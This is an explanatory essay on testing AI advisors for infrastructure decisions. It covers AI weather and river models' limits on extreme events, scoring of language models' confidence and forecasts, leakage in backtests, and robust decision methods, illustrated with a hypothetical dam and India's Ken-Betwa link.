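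A second *Comment on “The global tree restoration potential”* (2019), listed by the University of Twente, reinterpreted the paper's data and found that absorbing humanity's carbon dioxide emissions would take at least three times as much land.

None of the three errors would have lowered the model's test score, because testing on held-out satellite images only checks whether the model predicts tree cover correctly in protected areas. Estimating how much carbon new trees would add requires other evidence, and whether a savanna ought to become a forest is partly a question of values. An advisor assessing a land-use program should therefore say which step of the calculation the test score covers and what evidence supports the others.

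*Response to Comments on “The global tree restoration potential”* (Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, 2019) defended the original work. *Erratum for the Report* (Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, 2020), published in May 2020, corrected three points. The abstract now makes the weaker claim that tree restoration is one of the most effective ways of drawing down carbon. The correction came ten months after the headline number, long enough for a planting program to convert a good deal of grassland. By then, campaigners were already citing the original figures, and the World Economic Forum had launched its trillion-tree campaign in January 2020.

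### Tests on storms that the model never saw

Researchers can test extrapolation by removing the most extreme events from a model's training data and checking whether it can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals from one training set, which eliminated roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data instead but kept the strong storms. They tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms.

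All versions of the model forecast ordinary weather about equally well. On Hurricane Lee, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 strength, below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong storms kept the pressure above 980 hectopascals in every forecast. Its forecasts agreed with each other and gave no sign of the error.

When the team removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model regained some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

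In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimeters of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the highest value for that area in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. Further tests suggested that the models had learned from comparable storms at similar latitudes. The paper found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker storms. This is encouraging for a place whose future climate resembles another place's past, but less so for conditions that have never occurred anywhere.

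Researchers now dispute whether AI models generally fail to predict record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues tested three leading AI models and two operational variants on local heat, cold and wind records. A physics-based model from the European weather center beat them at nearly all lead times, and the AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. But each of these AI models issues a single forecast and is trained to keep it close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average will usually be less extreme than an outcome that researchers selected because it was extreme.

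AI systems that produce a range of forecasts do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 lay above every forecast in the European center's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. However, its comparison for the most extreme heat had only 28 cases, and much of the AI advantage there came from fewer false alarms. When the study repeated the older comparison of single forecasts, changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the ranking for temperature.

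Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and still favored physical models for record-breaking events. But they left out work not yet peer-reviewed, and they say that almost all the tests on records used models that produce a single forecast. An advisor should no longer repeat the general claim that AI cannot forecast events beyond the record, but it should not treat the newer results as proof that AI can extrapolate, since a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data.

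Cyclone forecasting has improved in the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports larger gains over the physical ensemble near these storms than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that gives about a day more warning of a storm's track, strength and size than leading operational models. Its developers trained it on a database of past cyclones, so its performance shows the value of keeping extremes in the training data.

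*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), another recent success, did withhold 96 extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and its generator still produced storms in the excluded range. The generator received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so it was not forecasting whether one would happen. Its output could still be useful to a dam designer, who mainly needs to know how bad a storm could get.

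All these weather forecasts start from measurements of today's atmosphere and extend only days ahead. A forecast of a dam's water supply extends decades ahead and has no such starting point, so accurate weather forecasts are weak evidence that a water-supply forecast will be accurate.

### River models and floods

River models matter more directly to dams, because engineers must design spillways for floods that may be larger than any on record. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM, a common type of neural network, on data from 196 Swiss river basins. They measured flow as a depth of water spread over the whole basin. The network's structure prevented it from predicting more than 73 millimeters a day, although its training data included a flood of 183 millimeters a day. In practice, its predictions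 never exceeded 60 millimeters a day, even when the team gave it 1,000 millimeters of rain a day.

This happens partly because the functions inside the network flatten out as their inputs grow, and partly because its gates block information about extreme rain. For the three events with the most runoff, the team compared a 50-year storm with a 300-year storm. Rainfall rose by 39%, but the network's predicted peak flow rose by only 6%. The peak predicted by a hybrid model, which combined the network with a simple water-balance model, rose by 51%. A larger network trained with more American data raised the practical limit to 110 millimeters, still far below the largest floods in its training data.

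Earlier studies that withheld large floods from training had more encouraging results. Baste and colleagues report that in one of them, an LSTM beat one traditional model on the most extreme events and came close to another. Performance seems to depend heavily on the training data. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a model of the Mississippi that failed badly on the unseen 2011 flood when the researchers set aside part of the 2002 and 2008 data for checking, but performed acceptably when they trained it on all of that data.

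### Checks that an advisor can run

An AI advisor should first measure how far the forecast lies from the training data. For a single quantity, it can adapt the measure that Van Velthoven and colleagues use for weather records:

d = (x − r) / s

Here x is the forecast value, r is the past record and s is how much the yearly extreme typically varies. A value of 2 means the forecast exceeds the record by twice that variation. For droughts the sign is reversed. The advisor also has to check combinations of variables. In Dubai, the wind and humidity were each within their past range, but together they carried an unprecedented amount of moisture. Such checks become difficult when a model has hundreds of inputs. A model can also fail when the distance is small, as the Swiss network did on floods smaller than those it had trained on.

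The advisor can also retrain the model without the most extreme events (the driest years for a water-supply dam, or the largest floods for a spillway) and test how well it predicts them. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting results by how rare the events are and checking forecasts against measurements that none of the models used. The advisor should also count false alarms, because a model that always predicts disaster will score well if the test includes only disasters. The main weakness of this test is that the record contains few extremes, and removing them can make the model worse than the one the sponsor will use. The test also cannot reproduce climate conditions that have not yet occurred.

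An advisor can also check a machine-learning forecast against a simple physical model. Suppose a basin gets 1,000 millimeters of rain a year, of which 700 evaporate and 300 reach the river. If warming raises evaporation by 5% and rainfall stays the same, the river loses 35 millimeters, or about 12% of its flow. If the machine-learning model predicts hardly any change, the advisor should find out why before passing on the forecast. But it should not assume that the physical model is right, because in tests by Li and colleagues, conventional physical models passed 76% of the checks that applied to them and AI models passed 74%. Two models fitted to the same short record can also agree because they share its errors.

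The advisor's intervals should widen as the forecast moves away from the data. A model's errors on extremes withheld from training are a better guide to how much they should widen than the spread of its own forecasts, which is unreliable here. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms underestimated Hurricane Lee in every forecast, so the true outcome lay outside its whole range. Suppose a flow model trained without the driest years overpredicted their flow by 25%, so that the river delivered only 80% of the forecast. If the invented dam's benefits are proportional to flow, the benefit in the dry case falls from $1.6 billion to $1.28 billion, and the loss grows from $0.4 billion to $0.72 billion. The advisor should report both losses and the number of dry years behind the correction. It should add that a drought worse than those years could push the loss past $0.72 billion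 by an amount the test cannot measure.

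## Testing whether an AI advisor's stated confidence is deserved

If the river turns dry, the hypothetical dam loses at least $0.4 billion, so officials will want to know how likely that is. An AI advisor can always give a percentage, but to judge whether to trust it, officials need to know how the advisor produced it and how the advisor's earlier forecasts turned out.

### Where the probability comes from

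The easiest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model answers in words ("likely") or with a number ("70%"). This works even when the developer hides the model's inner workings, but the answer is still generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found one sign of this imitation in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On one test, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, and people round in much the same way. Answers in words are harder to score, and the team dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" because it had no rule for converting them to numbers.

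Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If it predicts in 70 of 100 runs that the dam will finish within budget, they treat that as 70% confidence. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, FourCastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Lee were wrong when its training data contained no strong storms.

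Analysts with access to the model's internals can read the probability of an answer directly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the probability of "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This method is unreliable when the model reasons in writing first, because once it has written that the dam will overrun, its final answer is almost certain to match, even if it expressed doubts earlier. For the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the methods, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the internal probabilities, and often slightly better.

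### The Brier score

Once the confidence is a number, testers can score it in the same way whatever its origin. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty because a forecaster who states p when the true chance is q can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

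A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the tester groups together all forecasts that gave the same probability.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the share of events in it that happened. Despite the name, lower is better, and 0 means perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.
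- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened, or the base rate. The forecaster has no influence on it.

In the Oxford data, three in four dams went over budget, so the base rate for finishing within budget is 25% and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The table scores four hypothetical advisors on dams with this base rate. The last two advisors sort the dams into the same two equal groups, and 45% of one group and 5% of the other finish within budget.

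| Stated chance of finishing within budget | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.4225 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 45% for the better half, 5% for the worse half | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 80% for the better half, 40% for the worse half | 0.1225 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The advisor that always says 25% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a lender choose between a well-planned dam and a reckless one because it gives both the same chance. Expected calibration error, a common measure that averages the gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy, has the same weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an error of zero if its stated confidence always equals its average accuracy, even though that confidence does not distinguish its right answers from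 its wrong ones.

The last advisor in the table scores worse than the one that always estimates 25%, but it is more useful. It overstates every chance by 35 percentage points, so an official who knows its record can subtract 35 points from each estimate. No such correction would help the constant advisor, because it gives the same estimate every time. An approving body should therefore ask for reliability and resolution separately.

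It should also ask how many dams the score is based on. If an advisor gives each of 20 independent dams a 25% chance of finishing within budget, and that is the true chance, luck alone can move the share that do by about 19 percentage points either way. With 300 dams, the margin is about 5 points. A yes-or-no score also counts an overrun of 5% the same as one of 700%. To capture the difference, the advisor can forecast a cost for each dam that it has an 80% chance of staying under, and the tester can check whether about 80% of the dams do.

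### How well models judge their own answers

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right.

The overconfidence was greatest on hard questions. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. The team calculated the true chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, their stated chance was too low, at 80.5% compared with a true figure of 92.0%. People show the same pattern. A dam's sponsor usually wants a precise answer to a hard question, the kind on which this test found the most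 overconfidence. The stated confidence of models that reason at length before answering tracked the true chance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the other models.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, the same as the constant dam advisor. Lower scores are better, and five of the models did worse than this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released more recently than many of the others, came last at 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the best models' lead comes from answering more questions correctly.

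Developers have released newer models since these studies, so an approving body would have to repeat such tests on the advisor it uses. Neither study tested whether a client's arguments could lead a model to express less doubt.

### AI forecasters against skilled people

Forecasts are harder to test than quiz answers because nobody knows the outcome yet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar but not identical questions.

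Language models forecasting from memory still do only slightly better than the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216. Even this small lead may come partly from remembered outcomes, because one model's training data ran to January 2026.

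In the same study, scores varied far more between subjects than between versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, although the geopolitics figure is based on only 34 questions. An advisor with a good overall score may therefore do poorly on the subject that matters for a particular dam.

Systems that search for news and combine several models' forecasts do much better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that mixes questions from prediction sites with questions generated from data such as economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results are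 compatible with equal skill but do not prove it. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' company, Good Judgment, objects to comparing AI systems with this fixed 2024 baseline.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, close to a tie (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, now considers them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an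 AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the change of mind.

AI systems have therefore caught up with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. On many ForecastBench questions, however, the system receives a market price that sums up what other people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A dam forecast looks much further ahead, and no market sets a price on a dam's benefits in 2070, so an advisor would have nothing comparable to start from.

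Officials also need a conditional forecast of what will happen if they build the dam. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about a dam's effects. If governments tend to build dams where farming is already growing, farm incomes will be higher near new dams even if the dams contribute nothing. The institute is studying whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed. This will give some evidence about the skill, but researchers can't rerun a real dam project in the same way.

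### Benefits that take decades to settle

If construction of Sites Reservoir stays on schedule, auditors could score a forecast of its cost in 2034. Scoring a forecast of its benefits would take decades longer, and by then nobody will be using the model that made the forecast. The published tests cover much shorter periods. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May.

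Even after decades there would be little evidence, because dams in the same region share a climate, which tends to make their outcomes correlated. Twenty dams whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent dams.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, that a model can top a ranking by betting everything on one event, such as an election, that settles many questions at once. Suppose every dam on a river succeeds if the river stays wet and fails if it turns dry, and both are equally likely. An advisor that promises success for every dam scores a perfect 0 if the river stays wet and 1 if it turns dry. A calibrated advisor that gives each dam a 50% chance scores 0.25 either way, so the reckless advisor gets the better score half the time.

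Wrongful refusals of projects are hard to see and never enter the advisor's record, so an advisor that underestimates benefits could go uncorrected for a long time.

### Substitutes for waiting

Testers can score things that happen sooner, such as contractors' bids, spending after two years or electricity demand after five. This works fairly well for costs, because an early overrun is usually part of the final one. It works badly for water. Suppose one advisor expects the Colorado River to average 14.8 million acre-feet a year and another expects 13 million. If yearly flow typically varies by 4 million, the margin of error on the measured average shrinks to the 1.8 million between them only after about

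(1.96 × 4 / 1.8)² ≈ 19 years

This assumes that each year's flow is independent of the last. Runs of dry years would make the wait longer. An advisor could forecast next year's flow very well, but that wouldn't show whether its estimate of the long-run average is right.

Another substitute is to have the advisor forecast projects that are already finished. This gives an answer at once, but the model may have read how the projects turned out, a problem that researchers call leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaky forecast as a mixture:

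p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the weight that the model gives to the leaked outcome. Suppose that, without hindsight, a model would give Itumbiara a 70% chance of finishing within budget. The dam went over budget, so the squared error is 0.49. If w is 0.5, the forecast drops to 35% and the error to about 0.12. Giving the leaked outcome half the weight removes three-quarters of the error, so even a vague memory of a famous dam can make an advisor look far better than it is.

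Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. This comparison can wrongly suggest leakage, because models know more about the period close to that cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models failed a check of this kind on questions that all resolved after the cutoff, when the models could not have memorized the answers. The paper proposes looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with an older one whose training ended before the events. Both methods need many dated questions, and large dams are rare. Dams also take years to build, so if one won approval in 2015 and opened after the model's training ended, the model cannot know its final cost but may have read ten years of news about its delays.

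Telling the model to forget everything after a cutoff date does not help. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from after the cutoff. The paper's remedy is a program that checks the date of each claim in the model's reasoning and makes the model answer again without the claims that date from after the cutoff.

Date-limited searches can also leak later information. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues limited a web search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test covers only finished dams, the model can infer that each one was finished.

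Tests on past dams are still useful for rejecting an advisor, because one that does badly even with hindsight is unlikely to do better without it. To get evidence that an advisor's confidence is deserved, testers could record its forecasts for dams now under construction, with the date and the model version, and score them as the dams open.

Testers can also check whether an advisor's answers agree with each other, which requires no outcomes at all. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten such checks on models from that year. A rephrased question should get the same probability, and the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Conditional probabilities must also multiply correctly:

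P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

If an advisor says the river has a 50% chance of staying wet, and the dam has a 90% chance of paying off if the river does, the advisor must put the chance of both at 45%.

Models that violated the multiplication rule less also tended to forecast better. The correlation between violations and Brier score reached 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and about 0.7 on questions generated from news articles. Consistency across rephrased questions predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of about 0.6 on the first set and 0.13 to 0.24 on the second. These correlations arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy. A forecaster that always says 50% also passes several of the consistency checks.

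A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. An advisor that changes its odds of a dry river when someone rewords the question has no settled estimate, while one that repeats the sponsor's 50% every time is consistent but may still be inaccurate. The team also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, which could show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years, though that is still a small part of a dam's life.

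An advisor can still be honest about what its track record covers. For the invented dam, it could say that the 25% chance of finishing within budget is based on 245 past dams, and give its own score on similar forecasts. It should add that the 50% chance of a wet river is the sponsor's assumption, and that nobody has scored the advisor's forecasts of river flow decades ahead.

### Doubt that may not belong in a number

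Scoring works only if events will eventually settle the question. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that many professional doubts can't be settled this way. They separate epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could fill, from hermeneutic uncertainty, where people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways. A doctor can put a number on the chance that an infection is bacterial. But if a patient keeps returning with vague complaints that might point to abuse at home, the doctor has to judge whether asking would help or endanger the patient, and a percentage does not capture that judgment. Delacroix and colleagues fear that professionals who work with AI systems that only give percentages may lose the ability to notice hermeneutic uncertainty. They want the system to point it out and invite further inquiry,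 in language that members of the profession have worked out together.

Officials planning a dam may be unsure whether money can make up for flooding a burial ground. If an advisor said there was a 60% chance that it could, no later event would show whether the advisor was right.

The best reply is that people can misuse doubts stated without numbers. A sponsor that dislikes a forecast of low river flow could call it a matter of interpretation, and nobody could then hold its advisor to a figure. The approving body also has to approve or reject the project, and its decision implies something about the burial ground's value even if nobody states one. If the sponsor's other figures were right, approving the invented dam on economic grounds would mean valuing the loss of the burial ground at less than $0.8 billion. An advisor can point this out without claiming to know what the burial ground is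 worth.

Delacroix and colleagues accept numbers for questions such as the infection, so this reply does not refute them. The disagreement is mostly about which questions should get numbers and who decides. Their proposal relies on professional communities, which for a dam would mainly be engineers, hydrologists and economists, few of whom live in the valley. Their proposal for hospitals would include patient advocates, so a version for dams should include the people who would have to move.

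An advisor can identify forecasting questions by asking whether any later observation could show that its answer was wrong. River flow is a forecasting question because it can be measured later, even if nobody can yet give good odds. No measurement could show that an answer about the burial ground was wrong, so the advisor should describe the disagreement without giving a percentage.

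## Giving advice when no probability can be defended

In the invented dam example, officials have only the sponsor's untested estimate of a 50% chance that the river stays wet. If an AI advisor offered its own figure, officials would have two unproven numbers. The advisor could instead calculate how likely the river would have to be to stay wet before each option became the best choice, and let officials judge whether the chance is that high.

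### Running a plan through many futures

The best-known method for this kind of advice is robust decision making. RAND traces it to an argument over the organization's own combat simulations. In 1982, when a British fleet set out on the two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined and said that their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Researchers later made a method out of that answer by using imperfect models to find out where a plan would fail. It has five steps:

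1. List the aims, the options, the uncertain quantities and the relationships that connect them.
2. Run the models for every option over many possible futures.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. Compare the options, often by their regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future.
5. Use the failures to design better options, add futures that nobody had considered, and repeat the analysis.

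In an ordinary appraisal, people have to agree on the assumptions before analysts can rank the options. In robust decision making, analysts compare the options first, because people who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do.

Mistakes in the first step are hard to repair later. RAND gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, where most traffic forecasts ignored competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still had not attracted the predicted number of passengers. Running the forecasting models many times would not have helped, because they had no way to represent low-cost flights.

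Analysts can assess each aim separately instead of converting them all into money. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The researchers scored hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi separately, and kept the operating rules that no other rule beat on every aim. Even subtle changes in how they set up the problem changed which rules they kept.

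Analysts can often use models the sponsor already has. The Delta Independent Science Board's *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024) describes how a team led by RAND's Robert Lempert ran the models behind a Los Angeles water-quality plan through more than a hundred futures with different land use and rainfall. The California Department of Water Resources, which sponsors the Delta tunnel, has done something similar with its State Water Project. The project's deliveries were more sensitive to a loss of rain than to a gain, so if wetter and drier futures are equally likely, a forecast for the average climate will overstate average deliveries.

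### Finding the conditions for failure

Analysts call the search for failure conditions scenario discovery. It is easy when only two things are uncertain. In an example from Boston that Helgeson retells, the aim was a 95% chance of meeting the city's whole water demand in any given year. The researchers varied rainfall and temperature and drew a line between the climates in which the existing reservoirs met that aim and those in which they fell short. Climate scientists then only had to judge which side of the line the future climate would probably fall on, which is much easier than forecasting the local climate in detail.

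Nobody can draw such a line through 16 uncertain inputs. That was the number in a study of urban water demand in Southern California by David Groves and Lempert, which Helgeson also describes. They tested 24 strategies at 500 combinations of the inputs. They took the strategy that looked best under the state's own projections and counted it as a failure wherever another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for "boxes," ranges of a few inputs that contain many failures and few successes. Two measures show how good the boxes are:

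Coverage = failures inside the boxes / all failures

Density = failures inside a box / all futures inside that box

The researchers chose two boxes defined by only three of the 16 inputs: population growth, the cost of improving efficiency, and how much water people would save without being told to. In the "Rapid Growth" box, the strategy supplied too little water. In the "Soft Landing" box, it built too much. Together, the boxes contained 75% of the failures. The strategy failed in 61% of the futures inside "Rapid Growth" and 63% of those inside "Soft Landing." An advisor that reports "the plan fails if growth is rapid" should include these figures, because the strategy did well enough in the other 39% of "Rapid Growth" futures.

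For the invented dam, the search would return two simple conditions: a dry river, or a cost that more than doubles.

### Three options for the invented dam

Suppose the advisor adds the median overrun of 27% to the sponsor's estimate, which raises the dam's cost to $2.54 billion. The full dam then gains $1.46 billion if the river stays wet and loses $0.94 billion if it turns dry. The advisor also considers a smaller dam that the owners could extend in stages. It is assumed to gain $0.9 billion if the river stays wet and lose $0.2 billion if it turns dry. Building nothing counts as zero in both cases.

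| Option | Net value if wet | Net value if dry | Regret if wet | Regret if dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dam | +$1.46 billion | −$0.94 billion | 0 | $0.94 billion | $0.94 billion |
| Staged dam | +$0.90 billion | −$0.20 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.20 billion | $0.56 billion |
| No dam | 0 | 0 | $1.46 billion | 0 | $1.46 billion |

In a wet future the full dam is best, so the staged dam's regret is $1.46 billion minus $0.90 billion, or $0.56 billion. In a dry future building nothing is best, so each dam's regret equals its loss. The staged dam is never the best option in hindsight, but its maximum regret is the smallest of any option. Building nothing has the largest maximum regret.

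To find the switching points, let p be the chance that the river stays wet. The expected values, in billions of dollars, are:

Full dam = 1.46p − 0.94(1 − p) = 2.40p − 0.94

Staged dam = 0.90p − 0.20(1 − p) = 1.10p − 0.20

No dam = 0

The staged dam is better than no dam when 1.10p is greater than 0.20, and the full dam is better than the staged dam when 1.30p is greater than 0.74. It is therefore best to build nothing if the chance p is below about 18%, the staged dam if p is between about 18% and 57%, and the full dam if p is higher.

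Officials can use these two numbers to settle some arguments without agreeing on a probability. If the sponsor's hydrologist puts the chance of a wet river at 50% and an opponent's hydrologist says 25%, the staged dam is the better choice at either figure. Even at the sponsor's 50%, the staged dam has an expected gain of $0.35 billion and the full dam only $0.26 billion, so officials could turn down the full dam without disputing the sponsor's assumption. If the sponsor then raises its figure to 70%, the disagreement does affect the choice. Officials need evidence that the chance is above 57%, but they don't need to establish its exact value.

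A switching point's accuracy depends on the money figures used to calculate it. An expected value should use the mean overrun. With the 43% mean from the 184 combined records, the full dam would cost $2.86 billion and would need an 82% chance of a wet river to beat the staged dam, if the staged dam's figures stayed the same. The advisor should report both 57% and 82%, which are both higher than the sponsor's 50%.

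Regret has a different weakness, which a sponsor could exploit. Suppose the sponsor adds to the list an oversized dam that would gain $3.0 billion in a wet future and lose $3.5 billion in a dry one. The best result in a wet future is now $3.0 billion, so the maximum regret rises to $2.10 billion for the staged dam and $1.54 billion for the full dam. The full dam now has the lowest maximum regret, although neither dam has changed. The switching point between the two stays at 57%, so an advisor that reports regret should also report switching points.

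Other rules for choosing without probabilities lead to different answers. Picking the option with the best worst case would mean building no dam here, and would rule out almost any project that could lose money. Giving every future equal weight would lead to the staged dam. RAND considers no rule best in all circumstances and treats the choice of rule as part of setting up the problem. An advisor should therefore ask officials which rule they want before showing them the results.

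### Plans that change at a signpost

The staged dam is the beginning of an adaptive plan. Such a plan sets out what to build now, which signposts to monitor, what reading will trigger a change, and what the owners will do then. Helgeson gives an example from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions might trigger higher landing fees for the dirtiest planes. The owners of the invented dam could measure river flow and water demand and extend the dam once both had passed a stated level. (Keeping a choice open while information arrives has a value of its own.)

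The trigger has to leave time to act. The Delta Independent Science Board describes a plan for a flood-prone basin in Miami with 254,000 residents. Flood walls and pumps would work if the sea rose moderately, but only raising buildings and roads would keep the risk down after a large rise. The analysts suggested pumps for the near term, but also advised starting on the buildings and roads now because that work could take a long time. If a dam's second stage takes seven years to build, a trigger set at the start of a water shortage is seven years too late.

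River flow is also a noisy signpost. Suppose the river averages either 14.8 or 13 million acre-feet a year and varies as much as the Colorado, and the owners set the trigger halfway between the two. If each year's flow is independent, the average after ten years will fall on the wrong side of the trigger about 24% of the time. After 30 years the error rate is still about 11%. An advisor that recommends a signpost should calculate its error rate and look for others that become reliable sooner, such as demand.

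It is also unclear which of these planning methods works best. Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Battle of the Water Futures* that nobody has systematically tested approaches to water planning under uncertainty against each other. They set up a contest in which teams plan the next 75 years of a hypothetical Dutch water grid and may revise their plans every 25 years, after seeing what has happened.

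### The Ken-Betwa link

India is building the Ken-Betwa link, and the case for it depends on an estimate that outsiders cannot check. The link, the first of 30 such links, would carry water from the Ken, a river that the government says has a surplus, to the Betwa, which it says has too little. The Wire's *Ken-Betwa* describes a dam 77 meters high and about 2 kilometers long, and a 221-kilometer canal. Bhaduri's *Ken-Betwa river inter-linking* puts the cost at 446 billion rupees, roughly $5 billion, and reports that in July 2026 construction of the dam was advancing inside a tiger reserve. The government planned to finish by March 2030, according to its answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament.

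The government expects the link to irrigate 1.06 million hectares, bring drinking water to 6.2 million people and generate 103 megawatts of power, Counterview (2026) reports, but the flow data behind the claimed surplus are not public. Himanshu Thakkar, a critic of the project, told Dialogue Earth that he asked for the data as a member of the expert committee. He learned that even committee members could not see them, because the Ken belongs to the international Ganges basin, whose flow figures are a state secret. The Wire obtained internal documents showing that a report on the project kept old data on an official's instructions, and that three governments based their agreement on those data.

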